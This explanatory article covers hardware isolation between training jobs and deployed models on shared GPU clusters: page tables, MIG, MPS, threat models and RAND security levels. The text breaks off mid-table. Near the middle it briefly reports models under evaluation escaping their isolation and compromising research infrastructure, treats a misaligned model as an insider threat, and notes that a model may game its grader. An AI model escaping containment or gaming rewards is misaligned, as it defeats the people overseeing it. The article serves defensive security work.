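# Hardware isolation between training jobs and deployed models on shared accelerator clusters

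## What training jobs and deployed models share on a cluster

Hardware isolation uses physical components to limit what each program on a shared computer can read, change or contact. It matters for artificial intelligence because training jobs and deployed models often share an expensive cluster, which is thousands of accelerators wired together. Accelerators are processors built for AI arithmetic, such as NVIDIA's GPUs or Google's TPUs. A training job changes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, usually across many accelerators at once. A deployed model has fixed weights and answers requests from users or other programs, which engineers call serving or inference. A thief would mainly want the weights, though users' prompts are sensitive too. A tenant is any party or workload that the operator has to keep apart from others on the same hardware, so two jobs from one company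 can be two tenants.

### The machines

An accelerator sits in a server called a host. The host's CPU runs the operating system and the driver, which is the privileged software that sets up and controls the accelerator. *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (2026) describes a current host in Microsoft's Azure cloud with two 72-core CPUs, 1.7 TB of ordinary memory, and four NVIDIA B200 GPUs, each with 185 GB of its own fast memory. A full rack holds 18 of these hosts, or 72 GPUs.

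Two separate networks carry traffic between the GPUs. The scale-up fabric, here NVIDIA's NVLink, connects GPUs within a rack. The scale-out network connects the racks and reaches each GPU through that GPU's own network card. It supports remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine read or write another's memory without involving the other's CPU. In the racks that the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes, NVLink gives each GPU 1.8 TB per second, counting both directions, while the network between racks gives it 400 gigabits per second in each direction, so NVLink is about eighteen times faster.

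Many hosts are too small for an eight-GPU job. Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters*, reconstructed the layout of a large fleet at the Chinese company Alibaba and found that only 30.8% of the machines could hold one, though those machines contained 74.3% of the GPUs. About 78% of the job records were for exactly one accelerator. A one-GPU job on a large host will therefore often share it with other jobs.

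### One training step and one request

A training step starts when the host fetches a batch of examples from storage over the network into its own memory. The accelerator then copies them by direct memory access (DMA), in which a device reads or writes host memory without the CPU moving the data. The copy usually crosses the PCIe bus, the standard connection between a CPU and its devices (NVIDIA's Grace boards, like those in the Azure host, use a faster link). The accelerator runs the examples through the model, measures the error, and works backwards to compute a gradient, which gives the direction in which each weight should move.

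No single accelerator can do this for a large model. The Llama training runs in *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* combine three ways of dividing the work. Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic of each layer across several accelerators, which must exchange partial results at every layer, so engineers usually keep this traffic on the scale-up fabric. Pipeline parallelism gives successive layers to different accelerators. Data parallelism runs copies of the model on different examples, and the copies must combine their gradients before any copy updates its weights, which can send traffic across the whole scale-out network. The job also periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, to storage.

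A user's request takes a shorter path through the same equipment. It reaches a host over the network, the CPU turns the text into tokens (word fragments), and the driver passes the work to an accelerator that already holds the weights. Loading the weights on demand would be too slow. *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026) puts such cold starts at tens of seconds to minutes, because gigabytes of weights have to cross the network and the PCIe bus. The accelerator then processes the whole prompt in parallel, a phase called prefill, and stores intermediate results for every token in a part of its memory called the KV cache. In the next phase, decoding, it produces the answer one token at a time and reads all the weights again for each token. For long documents and conversations, the KV cache can grow to tens of gigabytes per session. Because the cache is computed from the user's text,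 it is as sensitive as the text itself.

If a deployed model spans several accelerators, serving it also uses the links between them, in shorter bursts and smaller messages than training does. Training jobs and deployed models can also share storage. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI laboratory, built one file system that loads training data, saves checkpoints and handles KV cache lookups for its deployed models.

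### Why operators mix the two

Serving demand changes by the hour and by the second. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) plots a day of Microsoft's request traffic in which the busiest minute carried 1.7 times the daily average. In one five-minute window, the busiest second reached 4.22 times the window's average. An operator that promises quick answers has to reserve accelerators for the peaks, which leaves those accelerators underused the rest of the time (*Valve*, 2026).

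Estimates of unused GPU capacity vary with what the researchers measured. Gao and colleagues replayed a production trace on eight GPUs and measured 18.9% average use of the arithmetic units, but they used a small model on a test bench rather than a live fleet. Zhang and Liao cite a review's estimate that typical GPU utilization in production clusters at several large companies is between 25% and 50%. The waste can be greater for models with few users. *ModelLess* (2026) calculated that taking GPUs away from a service after one minute without a request would free 47.8% of a week's GPU-time.

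*Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (Li, 2026) analysed 185 days of records from Alibaba's fleet and found its GPUs almost fully allocated. The idle capacity is inside accelerators that are already allocated, so using it means running a second workload on them, either alongside the owner's workload or while the owner isn't using them.

AI companies risk a lot of money when they decide how much computing capacity to buy. Buying too little turns customers away, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said there is "no hedge on earth" against buying too much, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). It is practical for Anthropic to switch chips between training and serving because it both trains and runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and NVIDIA's GPUs. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, reported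 that most chips in Amazon's Project Rainier served Claude, and that Anthropic trained on a portion of them in the evening and paused those runs by day, when requests increased. In an overview that Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces, DeepSeek described a similar schedule, with every node serving by day and some moving to research and training at night.

Reinforcement learning is another reason the two workloads share a cluster, because a single job includes both training and inference. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts (called rollouts), and a training step adjusts the weights towards what scored well. The new weights then go back to the accelerators that generate the next rollouts. Generating rollouts is inference, and it took over 70% of the time in the runs that Gao and colleagues profiled. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes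 using about 10,500 GPUs, with 3.9 to 5.4 on inference for each one on training.

Training needs fast links between GPUs, while rollouts can run on spare GPUs scattered around a data center. *Spotlight* (2026) lists spare GPUs at 71.5% less than reserved ones. Gao and colleagues ran rollouts on GPUs while they were serving users. Training throughput was 1.3 to 3.3 times that of systems with a fixed set of GPUs.

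The best recent evidence on how commonly clusters mix training and deployed models comes from Alibaba's fleet of 155,410 GPUs in 17 clusters, which runs training, live inference, batch inference and development work. Li found that within a cluster, when one type of work drew more power than usual, others tended to draw less, which is consistent with a scheduler dividing scarce GPUs among them. This evidence is indirect, because Li reconstructed power from scheduling records, and it doesn't show how often a training job and a deployed model shared a server, let alone a GPU. In its 2026 filing for a stock-market listing, Anthropic calls its computing capacity "a single, shared resource across all workloads", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. This describes a common pool but doesn't establish whether any chip does both jobs at once.

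Gao and colleagues, however, observe that many AI organizations keep training and serving in separate clusters, sometimes in separate data centers. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) also notes that many production deployments specialize in one or the other. Mixing is therefore established practice at some very large operators but not universal, and an auditor should ask whether a given operator's training and serving jobs share a pool, a network, a host or an accelerator.

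### Sharing in turn and sharing at the same time

Project Rainier's evening training is an example of sharing in turn, where one workload leaves before the other arrives. The danger is that the departing workload leaves something behind, such as a KV cache that nobody cleared from memory or a network permission that nobody withdrew. The turns can be much shorter than a night. In *TIDE* (2026), GPUs that finish generating rollouts switch to training within the same reinforcement learning step. Under the one-minute rule in *ModelLess*, a GPU's owner would reclaim it about 99 times a day, with a median gap of 62 seconds between the owner's uses. If another tenant borrowed the GPU during those gaps, it would need a clean-up at the start and end of each one.

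When a training job and a deployed model share a GPU at the same time, both stay in its memory. ByteDance runs a system called MuxFlow that can place several workloads on one GPU, and *Harvest* (2026) cites a rise in GPU memory use there from 42% to 48% once this sharing was on. One workload may be able to reach memory the other is using. Even if it can't, the time its own operations take while the two compete for a cache may reveal something about the other. This kind of unintended leakage, through timing or another shared effect, is called a side channel.

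Gao and colleagues chose simultaneous sharing because handing a GPU back to a deployed model means reloading the model, which takes tens of seconds, longer than users will wait. Operators therefore have a commercial reason to prefer simultaneous sharing, even though it is harder to secure.

### What separation has to protect

Memory reach and network reach are the two limits that matter for each workload. Memory reach is all the memory the workload can read or write, whether on its own accelerator, on another accelerator across the scale-up fabric, or in the host by DMA. Network reach is the set of machines it can exchange traffic with. Network reach can extend memory reach, because a workload with a network path to a machine that accepts RDMA may be able to read or write part of that machine's memory.

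Security engineers usually ask about three properties. Confidentiality fails if a training job reads a user's prompt out of a deployed model's KV cache; Noor and colleagues list leakage of prompts between tenants among the risks of shared serving memory. Integrity fails if the training job overwrites some of the deployed model's weights, so that users get different answers. Availability fails if the deployed model stops answering, for instance because faulty accelerator firmware crashes every job on the chip. A restriction may protect one property but not another. For example, making access to a deployed model's weights read-only protects their integrity but not their confidentiality, because anyone with that access can still copy them.

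Performance isolation, which keeps one workload from slowing another, is easily confused with data isolation, which keeps one workload from accessing another's data. *Determinism-Preserving GPU Spatial Sharing with Vitamin-E* (2026) ran training and inference simultaneously on one GPU and cut 99th-percentile inference latency by 8.1% to 58.4% compared with competing systems. This helps users and, in a loose sense, availability, but latency and throughput measurements can't show whether the training job could have read the inference job's memory. Conversely, one tenant can badly slow another by saturating a link even when neither can access the other's data. Vendors may use "isolation" in either sense, so buyers have to find out which is meant.

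### Virtual addresses and page tables

CPUs and GPUs both use page tables as the basic tool for limiting which memory a program can reach. Each program uses virtual addresses, which the hardware translates to physical ones through that program's own table. The table maps memory in fixed-size blocks called pages, which keeps it short.

Suppose pages are 4,096 bytes long, and a training job and a deployed model both read virtual address 20,500. Dividing by 4,096 gives page 5, with 20 bytes left over. For each program, the hardware looks up page 5 in that program's own table to find the physical page, then adds 20 to that page's starting address.

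| Program | Virtual address | Entry for page 5 | Physical address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training job | 20,500 | Physical page 812 | 812 × 4,096 + 20 = 3,325,972 |
| Deployed model | 20,500 | Physical page 97 | 97 × 4,096 + 20 = 397,332 |

The same virtual address can lead to different physical memory in different programs' page tables. As long as no entry in the training job's table points to physical page 97, the job has no virtual address that reaches that page. Using an address without an entry triggers a fault instead of a read. Entries also carry permissions, so a table can allow a program to read a page but not write to it. On a GPU, an entry may point beyond the chip's own memory, to the host's memory or to another GPU's across the fabric, so the tables largely determine which memory a job can reach.

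The protection has gaps. The driver normally writes the GPU's tables, so anyone who takes over the driver can add an entry for page 97 to the training job's table. The tables control which programs can reach a page but don't erase its old data, so if the driver gives page 97 to the training job without erasing it, the page may still contain old prompts. Two programs with separate pages can also still compete for the same cache.

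### Who configures each component, and what enforces separation

The software company Red Hat divides GPU isolation into four layers: the hardware, the fabric between GPUs, the virtualization software that presents devices to tenants, and the scheduler that assigns them. The table below splits these layers more finely and adds storage and the scale-out network. "Control plane" means the software that assigns devices, partitions and network routes to tenants. A hypervisor is software that runs several virtual machines on one host.

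| Shared component | Who configures it | What enforces separation |
|---|---|---|
| Host CPU and memory | Operating system or hypervisor | The CPU's page tables |
| Accelerator driver | Host administrator, or the tenant inside its own virtual machine | The driver's own checks if tenants share it; the virtual machine boundary if each has a separate copy |
| PCIe bus and DMA | Operating system or hypervisor | The IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which host memory a device can reach |
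| Accelerator memory | Driver | The accelerator's page tables |
| Accelerator caches and arithmetic units | Driver, on the operator's instructions | Hardware partitions such as NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), if the operator turns them on; otherwise mostly scheduling |
| Accelerator firmware | Vendor writes it, operator installs it | No separate copy per tenant: every job on the chip depends on the same firmware |
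| Scale-up fabric | Control plane | Partitions of the fabric, if the operator sets them up |
| Scale-out network | Network administrators and control plane | Rules in switches and network cards |
| Shared storage | Storage administrators | Permissions that the storage software checks |
| Scheduler | Platform team | Software rules and the labels on each machine |

Red Hat attributes most production failures in shared GPU systems to mismatched layers rather than hardware limits. It offers no incident counts, but the mechanism is plausible. In its example, a host has GPUs 0 to 3 in one fabric domain and 4 to 7 in another. If the scheduler ignores these domains and assigns GPUs 1 and 5 to the same job, the job runs slowly because the two GPUs lack a fast link. The opposite mistake is worse for security. It occurs when the scheduler assigns GPUs 1 and 2 to different tenants but the fabric still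 lets the two GPUs exchange data.

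## Deciding what to keep apart, and from whom

A fabric that lets two tenants' GPUs exchange data is a fault only if someone has decided to keep those tenants apart. Operators should make that decision before choosing hardware, because each isolation feature stops only some attackers from reaching some things, and an operator who starts with a vendor's feature list may pay for protection against the wrong attackers. They should also decide early, because security features in accelerators take years to develop. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) therefore tells AI companies to approach chip vendors while the architecture can still be changed.

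A usable isolation requirement has four parts: the asset, the property to protect (confidentiality, integrity or availability), the attacker, and what the attacker already controls. Without these, a requirement like "keep training and serving isolated" is too vague to test or to guide equipment purchases. A tester can check a requirement like "someone who has taken over the software that runs customers' code cannot read the fine-tuning job's weights" by starting with control of that software and trying to read the weights. What the attacker already controls often determines which hardware is sufficient. For example, page tables can stop an attacker who controls one program but not one who controls the driver.

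### An example server

Suppose an AI company rents a cluster of eight-GPU servers from a cloud provider. On one server, GPUs 0 to 3 serve a model to the public over the internet. The service includes a tool that runs Python code, written by customers or by the model, on the host's CPU. GPUs 4 to 7 run a confidential fine-tuning job, which trains an existing model further on specialized data. The job uses reinforcement learning, so it also needs grading code.

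The model in the fine-tuning job is unreleased and has 1 TB of weights. If each GPU has 185 GB of memory, like the B200s in Microsoft's hosts, the job's four GPUs have 740 GB in total, which is too little for the weights alone. The job therefore also uses GPUs in other servers, and its gradients cross the scale-out network. Within the server, both workloads share a host, a driver and a scale-up fabric. When there are few requests, the company would also like to lend the job part of GPU 3. Once the job finishes, the company puts the new weights into public service.

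### What to protect

| Asset | Where it is | If an attacker reads it | If an attacker changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased weights | Training GPUs, checkpoints in storage | The attacker has the model | The model misbehaves, perhaps only on a secret trigger |
| Training data | Storage, host memory, training GPUs | Confidential records leak | The model learns what the attacker wants |
| Gradients | Training GPUs, fabric, scale-out network | They reveal something about the data and the weights | The weights move in the wrong direction |
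| Grading code | The grader's host | A model can learn to satisfy the grader without doing the task | Training rewards the wrong behavior |
| User prompts | Serving host, KV cache, logs | Users lose their privacy | Users get answers to questions they didn't ask |
| Credentials | Host memory, configuration files | The attacker can log in elsewhere | The attacker can lock out the owner |

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) identifies unreleased weights as the most important asset in a research cluster. RAND (2024), an American policy research organization, explains that someone who steals weights avoids the cost of training, which was reportedly $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief pays only to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

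A limit on outgoing traffic can make 1 TB of weights impractically slow to steal, but a password or access key fits in a single network packet and may give an attacker access to a machine that stores the weights.

If the fine-tuning job had started from a published model, an attacker who recorded every gradient and knew the job's settings could have replayed the updates and obtained the fine-tuned weights. The links that carry gradients can therefore expose the whole model. This risk is easy to overlook because each gradient looks harmless and exists only briefly.

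The table leaves out know-how, meaning the techniques that make one company's training work better than another's. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that know-how is spread over code, documents, conversations and people's memories, and that a brief chat can reveal some of it. Hardware isolation can protect the copy in the training job's code but can't stop someone from revealing know-how in conversation, so it would be an overstatement to write in a requirement that partitioning a server will keep "our methods" secret.

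### Who might attack, and from where

A customer who can run code starts in the serving workload's code tool, which runs on the same host CPU as the fine-tuning job. Removing the tool wouldn't fully remove this threat, because a customer could still trigger code execution with prompts that exploit flaws in the software around the model. RAND includes such prompts among its 38 routes to stolen weights.

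A compromised software dependency is a package that an attacker altered before the company installed it. If the fine-tuning job loads one, the package runs with all the job's permissions, and no partition between jobs can stop it from reading weights that the job has to read. The company can restrict which packages it installs and where the job can send data. Thiergart and colleagues allow only tested and signed code next to the most sensitive weights and ban interactive coding there, restrictions that many research teams would find hard to work under.

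RAND's experts worried about insiders more consistently than about most other threats, but they disagreed about how many people should have access to weights. Some wanted to limit the number to the low tens, and others thought that unnecessary or unworkable. RAND's own benchmark for stopping insiders allows at most 20 people to copy the weights. On a shared cluster, the administrators of the control plane deserve the same attention, because they can get past a partition by reconfiguring it.

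The infrastructure operator, here the cloud provider, controls the host and can physically open the server. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) calls for keeping weights out of reach of unauthorized cloud engineers and data center technicians, and of anyone abusing their credentials. This requires encryption that the accelerator controls, because the provider controls nearly everything else.

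A deployed model acting as an agent belongs on the list because of an incident in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that models under internal evaluation got around their isolation and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure.

A language model can't read memory directly, because it only produces tokens that other software acts on. An attack by the model would start from whatever runs its commands or from a program that an unusual output could compromise, so OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) requires stronger isolation for both. On the example server, the same tool runs customers' code and the model's code, so one boundary can contain both attackers if it is strong enough for the more capable one.

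Thiergart and colleagues class a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developer didn't intend, as a distinct form of insider threat. Their first draft includes no measures specific to it because, they argue, defenses against foreign states largely overlap with defenses against such a model. That seems right for limits on memory and network reach. It is less convincing for the rest of their standard, because much of it concerns vetting staff through methods such as background checks, which don't apply to a model.

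### Which flows to permit

After listing assets and attackers, the designer can decide which data may move between workloads. The matrix below shows these decisions for the example. Each row is a source and each column a destination, and any flow not listed is forbidden. "Required" marks flows the company can't forbid without stopping the work.

| From / to | Training | Evaluation | Serving | Storage |
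|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Required: gradients among the job's own GPUs | Required: attempts to grade | None | Required: checkpoints and finished weights |
| Evaluation | Required: grades | Its own traffic | None | Required: test results and approvals |
| Serving | None | None | Required: partial results among its own GPUs | Optional: logs |
| Storage | Required: starting weights and training data | Required: finished weights, tests and grading code | Required: approved weights | Optional: backups |

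New weights have to get from training to serving. In this design they go through storage, so training and serving never need a direct connection. This flow can't be blocked, so the requirement has to restrict it to weights that evaluation has approved, which serving can read but not write to. Each read also sends information from serving to storage, including which file was requested and when.

The exchange between training and evaluation is risky because the grader may have to run the model's attempts as code. But the grader can return as little as one number per attempt, so the company can put it in its own sandbox, let only numbers out, and never send the grading code to the training job.

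Companies may also want to train on users' conversations. The optional flow from serving to storage would then become the first half of a path into training. Thiergart and colleagues would hold all outside data in a physically separate staging area until automated screening clears it, with people reviewing what the screening flags. They also concede that nobody can yet reliably detect malicious content from a skilled attacker. Until someone can, keeping the flow from storage to training closed is safer than relying on screening.

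Scheduling decisions can change the matrix. If the company in the example generated rollouts on its serving GPUs, as Gao and colleagues did, it would have to send unreleased weights from training to those GPUs after every update. A cell that was empty would then contain the most sensitive flow in the cluster. The gain in throughput may be worth it, but whoever approves the schedule should know that it also changes the security requirement.

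Thiergart and colleagues instead draw the boundary around every system that needs direct access to protected weights, whether for training, fine-tuning or inference, and call the result a weight enclave. Experiments that AI models write and run stay outside. This suits a company that mainly fears theft of the weights. It doesn't keep a training job away from users' prompts if both are in the enclave, so a company that wants to protect prompts also needs isolation within the enclave.

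### What OpenAI asked for in 2024, and what followed

Model weights are useful only on machines that users or researchers can reach, unlike the master keys behind website certificates, which can stay offline permanently. Because of this difficulty, OpenAI proposed six measures in May 2024, two of which directly concern shared hardware.

OpenAI proposed trusted computing for accelerators. Each GPU would prove cryptographically that it is genuine and unaltered, weights would stay encrypted until they were on the GPU, and only GPUs belonging to authorized parties could decrypt them. OpenAI also proposed network and tenant isolation. Sensitive workloads would run cut off from the internet, and an attacker inside one tenant could not compromise weights stored in another. OpenAI conceded that the GPU technology was only just reaching the market and might not succeed. Two years later, Thiergart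 and colleagues still found gaps, noting that memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depends on a protected environment on the host's CPU rather than on the accelerator alone.

In June 2024 OpenAI said that its research clusters denied outgoing connections by default, required several people to approve access to stored weights, and added a further layer of isolation for some higher-risk tasks. It did not name its own models as possible attackers in either of the 2024 posts.

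By August 2026 that had changed. OpenAI reported that it had removed potentially vulnerable shared services and designed its network controls so that one compromised workload or service doesn't by itself give access to the internet or another internal network. The work delayed frontier research, and many workloads were still paused at the time of the report. The rule about a single compromise is worth copying because it is specific enough to test. In the example, taking over the code tool must not be enough to reach the fine-tuning job's network.

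### RAND's security levels

A customer with a code tool may be a student or an intelligence agency, so a requirement also needs to state how capable the attacker is. RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, provide a common scale, and each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Measures that bear on shared hardware |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and logs |
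| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights only on servers, encrypted in storage, with every copy monitored |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | No machine shared with less secure uses; two independent layers of defense |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Physically separate setups for weights; hardware limits on output; confidential computing (trusted execution environments) when available; four layers |
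| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, except for production use; eight layers |

RAND counts a layer as independent if it should hold even after every other layer has failed. Two checks that rely on the same driver therefore count as one layer.

The levels are based on expert judgment rather than data on break-ins. RAND interviewed 32 specialists, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought SL3's measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The levels also cover only the theft of weights, so a cluster could meet SL3 and still let a training job read users' prompts or alter a deployed model.

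Later work has widened the scope. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposed a national effort to reach the top level, which RAND had called impossible in 2024. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, published the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues a year later. The standard covers integrity and availability as well as confidentiality, and assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The network it describes has no outside connections, so it applies to a company's internal use of a model but not to a public service. In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale to know-how, with five matching levels and 44 routes of attack. Their central principle is compartmentalization, which means limiting where a complete method exists and who can see it.

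Companies can choose whether to follow any of this. According to AI Lab Watch, Google DeepMind's safety framework has recommended protection from roughly SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model can do. AI Lab Watch found no details that would make the plans credible. RAND has since outlined ways to enforce security standards, including government regulation and certification by an industry consortium.

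The example server fails SL3 because its public code tool, a less secure use, shares a machine with unreleased weights. RAND calls for a separate machine, so better partitions inside the server wouldn't help. The company could settle for SL2, but RAND leaves insiders out of that level's threat model, so the company would have to plan for insider threats itself.

The company should probably pay for a separate machine for its most valuable weights. If it shares a server anyway to use idle capacity, it should write down what the server has to withstand. That can't include a shutdown by the cloud provider's staff, who can always switch the server off.

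| Attacker | Already controls | Must not be able to |
|---|---|---|
| Customer or deployed model | The code tool and its operating system | Read or change the fine-tuning job's memory, or contact its machines |
| Customer or deployed model | The whole serving workload | Change the approved weights in storage |
| Compromised package | The fine-tuning job | Read users' prompts, or send data anywhere except the job's own machines, the grader and storage |
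| Insider | One administrator's account | Copy the weights or change a partition without a second person's approval |
| Cloud provider's staff | The host, its driver and the network | Read the weights, the training data or users' prompts |

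## Dividing one accelerator between jobs

The company in the example would like to lend part of GPU 3 to its fine-tuning job when there are few requests, so it has to choose how to divide the GPU. The table lists the main methods from weakest to strongest isolation, but the order is approximate because a method can protect one property well and another badly. For example, time-slicing contains crashes better than NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS).

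| Method | What separates memory | What jobs still share | If one job crashes | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | Page tables | The whole GPU, in turns | Others usually continue | Development, rarely used services |
| MPS | Page tables | Compute units, caches, one GPU context | Others usually stop too | One team's cooperating programs |
| Software bounds checks | Extra instructions at each memory access | Address space, context, compute units, caches | Others survive stray memory accesses, but perhaps not other faults | Experiments on GPUs without hardware partitions |
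| Time-sliced virtual GPU | Page tables and a virtual machine boundary | Compute units, caches, host software | Others usually continue | Tenants who need their own operating system |
| MIG | Page tables and dedicated memory hardware | Driver, firmware, PCIe bus | Others usually continue | Small deployed models, light training |
| Whole device | A separate chip | Host, links between GPUs | Others usually continue | Large training jobs, sensitive work |

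### Time-slicing

Every program on an NVIDIA GPU runs in a context, which resembles a process on a CPU and has its own page table. By default, contexts take turns on the GPU (Gu, Levine and colleagues, *Behind Bars*). At each switch, the GPU saves the outgoing job's state to its own main memory and discards its cached address translations (Pavlidakis, Vasiliadis and colleagues, *Guardian*, 2024).

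Sources disagree about whether time-slicing isolates jobs that share a GPU. NVIDIA warns in *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* that it provides no memory or fault isolation, and AWS warns in *Use time-slicing with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* that it provides no memory isolation. But Pavlidakis and colleagues write that it provides both memory and fault isolation, and *Towards Efficient and Practical GPU Multitasking in the Era of LLM* (2025) also says that it provides fault isolation.

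The most likely explanation is that "memory isolation" has two meanings here. Separate page tables stop a training job from reading a deployed model's pages, but nothing reserves memory for either. The training job could fill the GPU's memory and leave the deployed model with no room for its KV cache. Buyers should still plan around the vendors' warnings, because a property that NVIDIA disclaims in its own guide is a poor basis for a security requirement.

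Time-slicing doesn't reserve computing time for each tenant either. NVIDIA explains that the GPU gives every process an equal share, and that a tenant can start any number of processes. If a training job starts nine processes and a deployed model has one, the model gets a tenth of the time.

### Multi-Process Service

A job that can't fill the GPU during its turn leaves the rest of the GPU idle. MPS avoids this waste by running several jobs, called clients, at the same time. A server process gathers their work into one shared context. According to NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS*, each client still has a fully isolated address space.

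Because clients share a context, a crash in one can stop the others. If a client causes a fatal fault, such as by accessing an address with no page table entry, NVIDIA's software reports the fault to every client on the affected GPUs, and all of them must exit. The failure can also spread between GPUs. In NVIDIA's example, a fault on GPU 0 stops a client that uses only GPU 1, because another client uses both.

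Suppose MPS manages all eight GPUs on the example server, each workload runs as a single client, and the fine-tuning job borrows part of GPU 3. A fatal fault in either workload would then stop both workloads on all eight GPUs.

*Characterization-Guided GPU Fault Resilience in NVIDIA MPS* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) identifies which of these crashes software can contain. It classifies 19 fault scenarios, 14 of them invalid memory accesses and five of them errors in a compute unit, such as an illegal instruction. Memory faults matter most in practice because they are the most common. They made up 94% of GPU faults in a study of 2.1 million H100 GPU-hours that the paper cites.

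For memory faults, researchers changed the open-source part of NVIDIA's driver so that it redirects the bad access to a dummy page, then suspends and ends only the faulty job. A language model sharing the GPU kept serving with no visible drop in throughput. Closed firmware handles compute-unit errors, so the researchers couldn't contain those. Instead, they kept a standby copy of the model's software outside NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS), with access to the weights already in GPU memory. It resumed service in 355 milliseconds, compared with 5.5 seconds for a standby that had to reload the weights from host memory. These experiments measured availability after crashes and don't show whether a hostile client could read another client's data.

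NVIDIA has since added its own partial remedy. From driver version r610, an operator can reserve compute units for each client, and the driver can then contain faults that arise in those units, according to NVIDIA's *Common Tasks*. Other clients can't use idle reserved units, so the operator loses some of the efficiency that made MPS attractive.

NVIDIA's *CUDA Toolkit 13.4 Adds Windows on Arm Support* announces another control, memory limits for each container. A container is a packaged program that shares the host's operating system. Each one gets a hard limit, which it can't exceed, and a soft limit, which it can. According to NVIDIA's *MPS v3 Memory Partitioning*, if a client within its soft limit runs out of memory, MPS can end a client that has exceeded its own. An operator could therefore give a training job a low soft limit, so that MPS can end it when a deployed model needs the memory.

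Two MPS settings can mislead an auditor. MPS normally accepts clients from only one user account at a time, but it has a multi-user mode that NVIDIA says removes isolation between users. MPS can also split a B200 or B300 GPU into two "locality domains" of 70 compute units each. Software lists the domains as separate devices, but each can directly address the other's memory.

### Checking memory accesses in software

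If jobs share one address space, page tables can't keep them apart, but software can by altering the jobs' GPU programs, called kernels. *Guardian*, a system by Pavlidakis and colleagues, gives each job one continuous block of GPU memory and inserts two instructions at every read or write to force the address into that block.

The arithmetic is simple because every block's size is a power of two. Suppose a training job has the 16 GB block from 32 GB to 48 GB and tries to read address 50 GB, which belongs to a deployed model. The inserted code divides the address by 16, takes the remainder of 2, and adds it to the block's start, so the job reads its own data at 34 GB instead. The deployed model's data stays private, and the stray access doesn't cause a fault that would stop both jobs.

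With *Guardian*'s checks, machine learning programs ran 9% slower on average than without them, and about 5% slower than under MPS. But because *Guardian* runs jobs side by side, a group of jobs finished 37% sooner than with time-slicing.

The protection depends on every kernel passing through *Guardian*, so only a separate manager process is allowed to use the GPU. The researchers left some types of GPU memory for future work and excluded side channels and denial-of-service attacks. Other research groups have proposed their own checkers, and *Towards Standardized Evaluation of GPU Memory Safety with GMSBench* (2026) offers a common set of tests for comparing them. Until such tests have a longer record, an operator shouldn't rely on software checks alone to protect a confidential training job from strangers' code.

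### Virtual GPUs

A virtual GPU gives each virtual machine what appears to be its own GPU. Each tenant runs its own operating system and driver, so an attacker who takes over one tenant's driver doesn't automatically control another's. But the host runs the software that divides the physical GPU, and a flaw in that software could expose every tenant.

NVIDIA offers two main kinds of virtual GPU. One time-slices the compute units among virtual machines, and the other gives each virtual machine a hardware partition. NVIDIA's comparison from the time of its A100 GPU lists separate address spaces and fault tolerance for both. It gives a maximum of ten time-sliced virtual GPUs or seven partitioned ones per physical GPU. On some newer GPUs, operators can combine the two by time-slicing several virtual machines within one partition. NVIDIA recommends this for serving many models at once or for light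 training.

### Multi-Instance GPU

MIG, which NVIDIA introduced with the A100 in 2020, divides the GPU's hardware as well as its address space. When a compute unit reads data that isn't in its own small cache, the request crosses an on-chip switch, called the crossbar, to the L2 cache, which all the compute units share when MIG is off. If the L2 cache doesn't have the data, a memory controller fetches it from the GPU's main memory over a DRAM channel.

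MIG gives each partition, called an instance, its own compute units, crossbar ports, L2 cache slices, memory controllers and DRAM channels. A training job in one instance therefore can't push a deployed model's data out of another instance's cache or use up its memory bandwidth. Gu and colleagues confirmed on an H100 that programs in different instances can't evict each other's cached data, but they found a subtler timing leak between instances.

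All instances still share the GPU's driver, the chip's firmware and its PCIe connection. Red Hat points out that someone who takes over the driver can defeat the partition. NVIDIA's later versions can give each instance a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the host's own software can't read, which would reduce the reliance on the driver.

NVIDIA's *Supported GPUs* lists a maximum of seven instances for the H100 and B200, four for the RTX PRO 6000 and two for the RTX PRO 5000. An operator can also time-slice an instance, but the jobs sharing it then have only the protection of time-slicing. Kubernetes normally marks time-sliced devices by adding "SHARED" to the product name in the machine's labels, but one setting moves the mark to the name of the resource that jobs request. An auditor should check both names before accepting that each tenant has an instance to itself.

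### Dividing an 80 GB GPU

An H100 with 80 GB of memory has eight memory slices of 10 GB but only seven compute slices. Operators choose from a fixed list of instance sizes, and some layouts leave capacity idle because the numbers of memory and compute slices differ. The figures below follow from NVIDIA's *Supported MIG Profiles*.

| Layout | Memory in use | Compute in use | Left idle |
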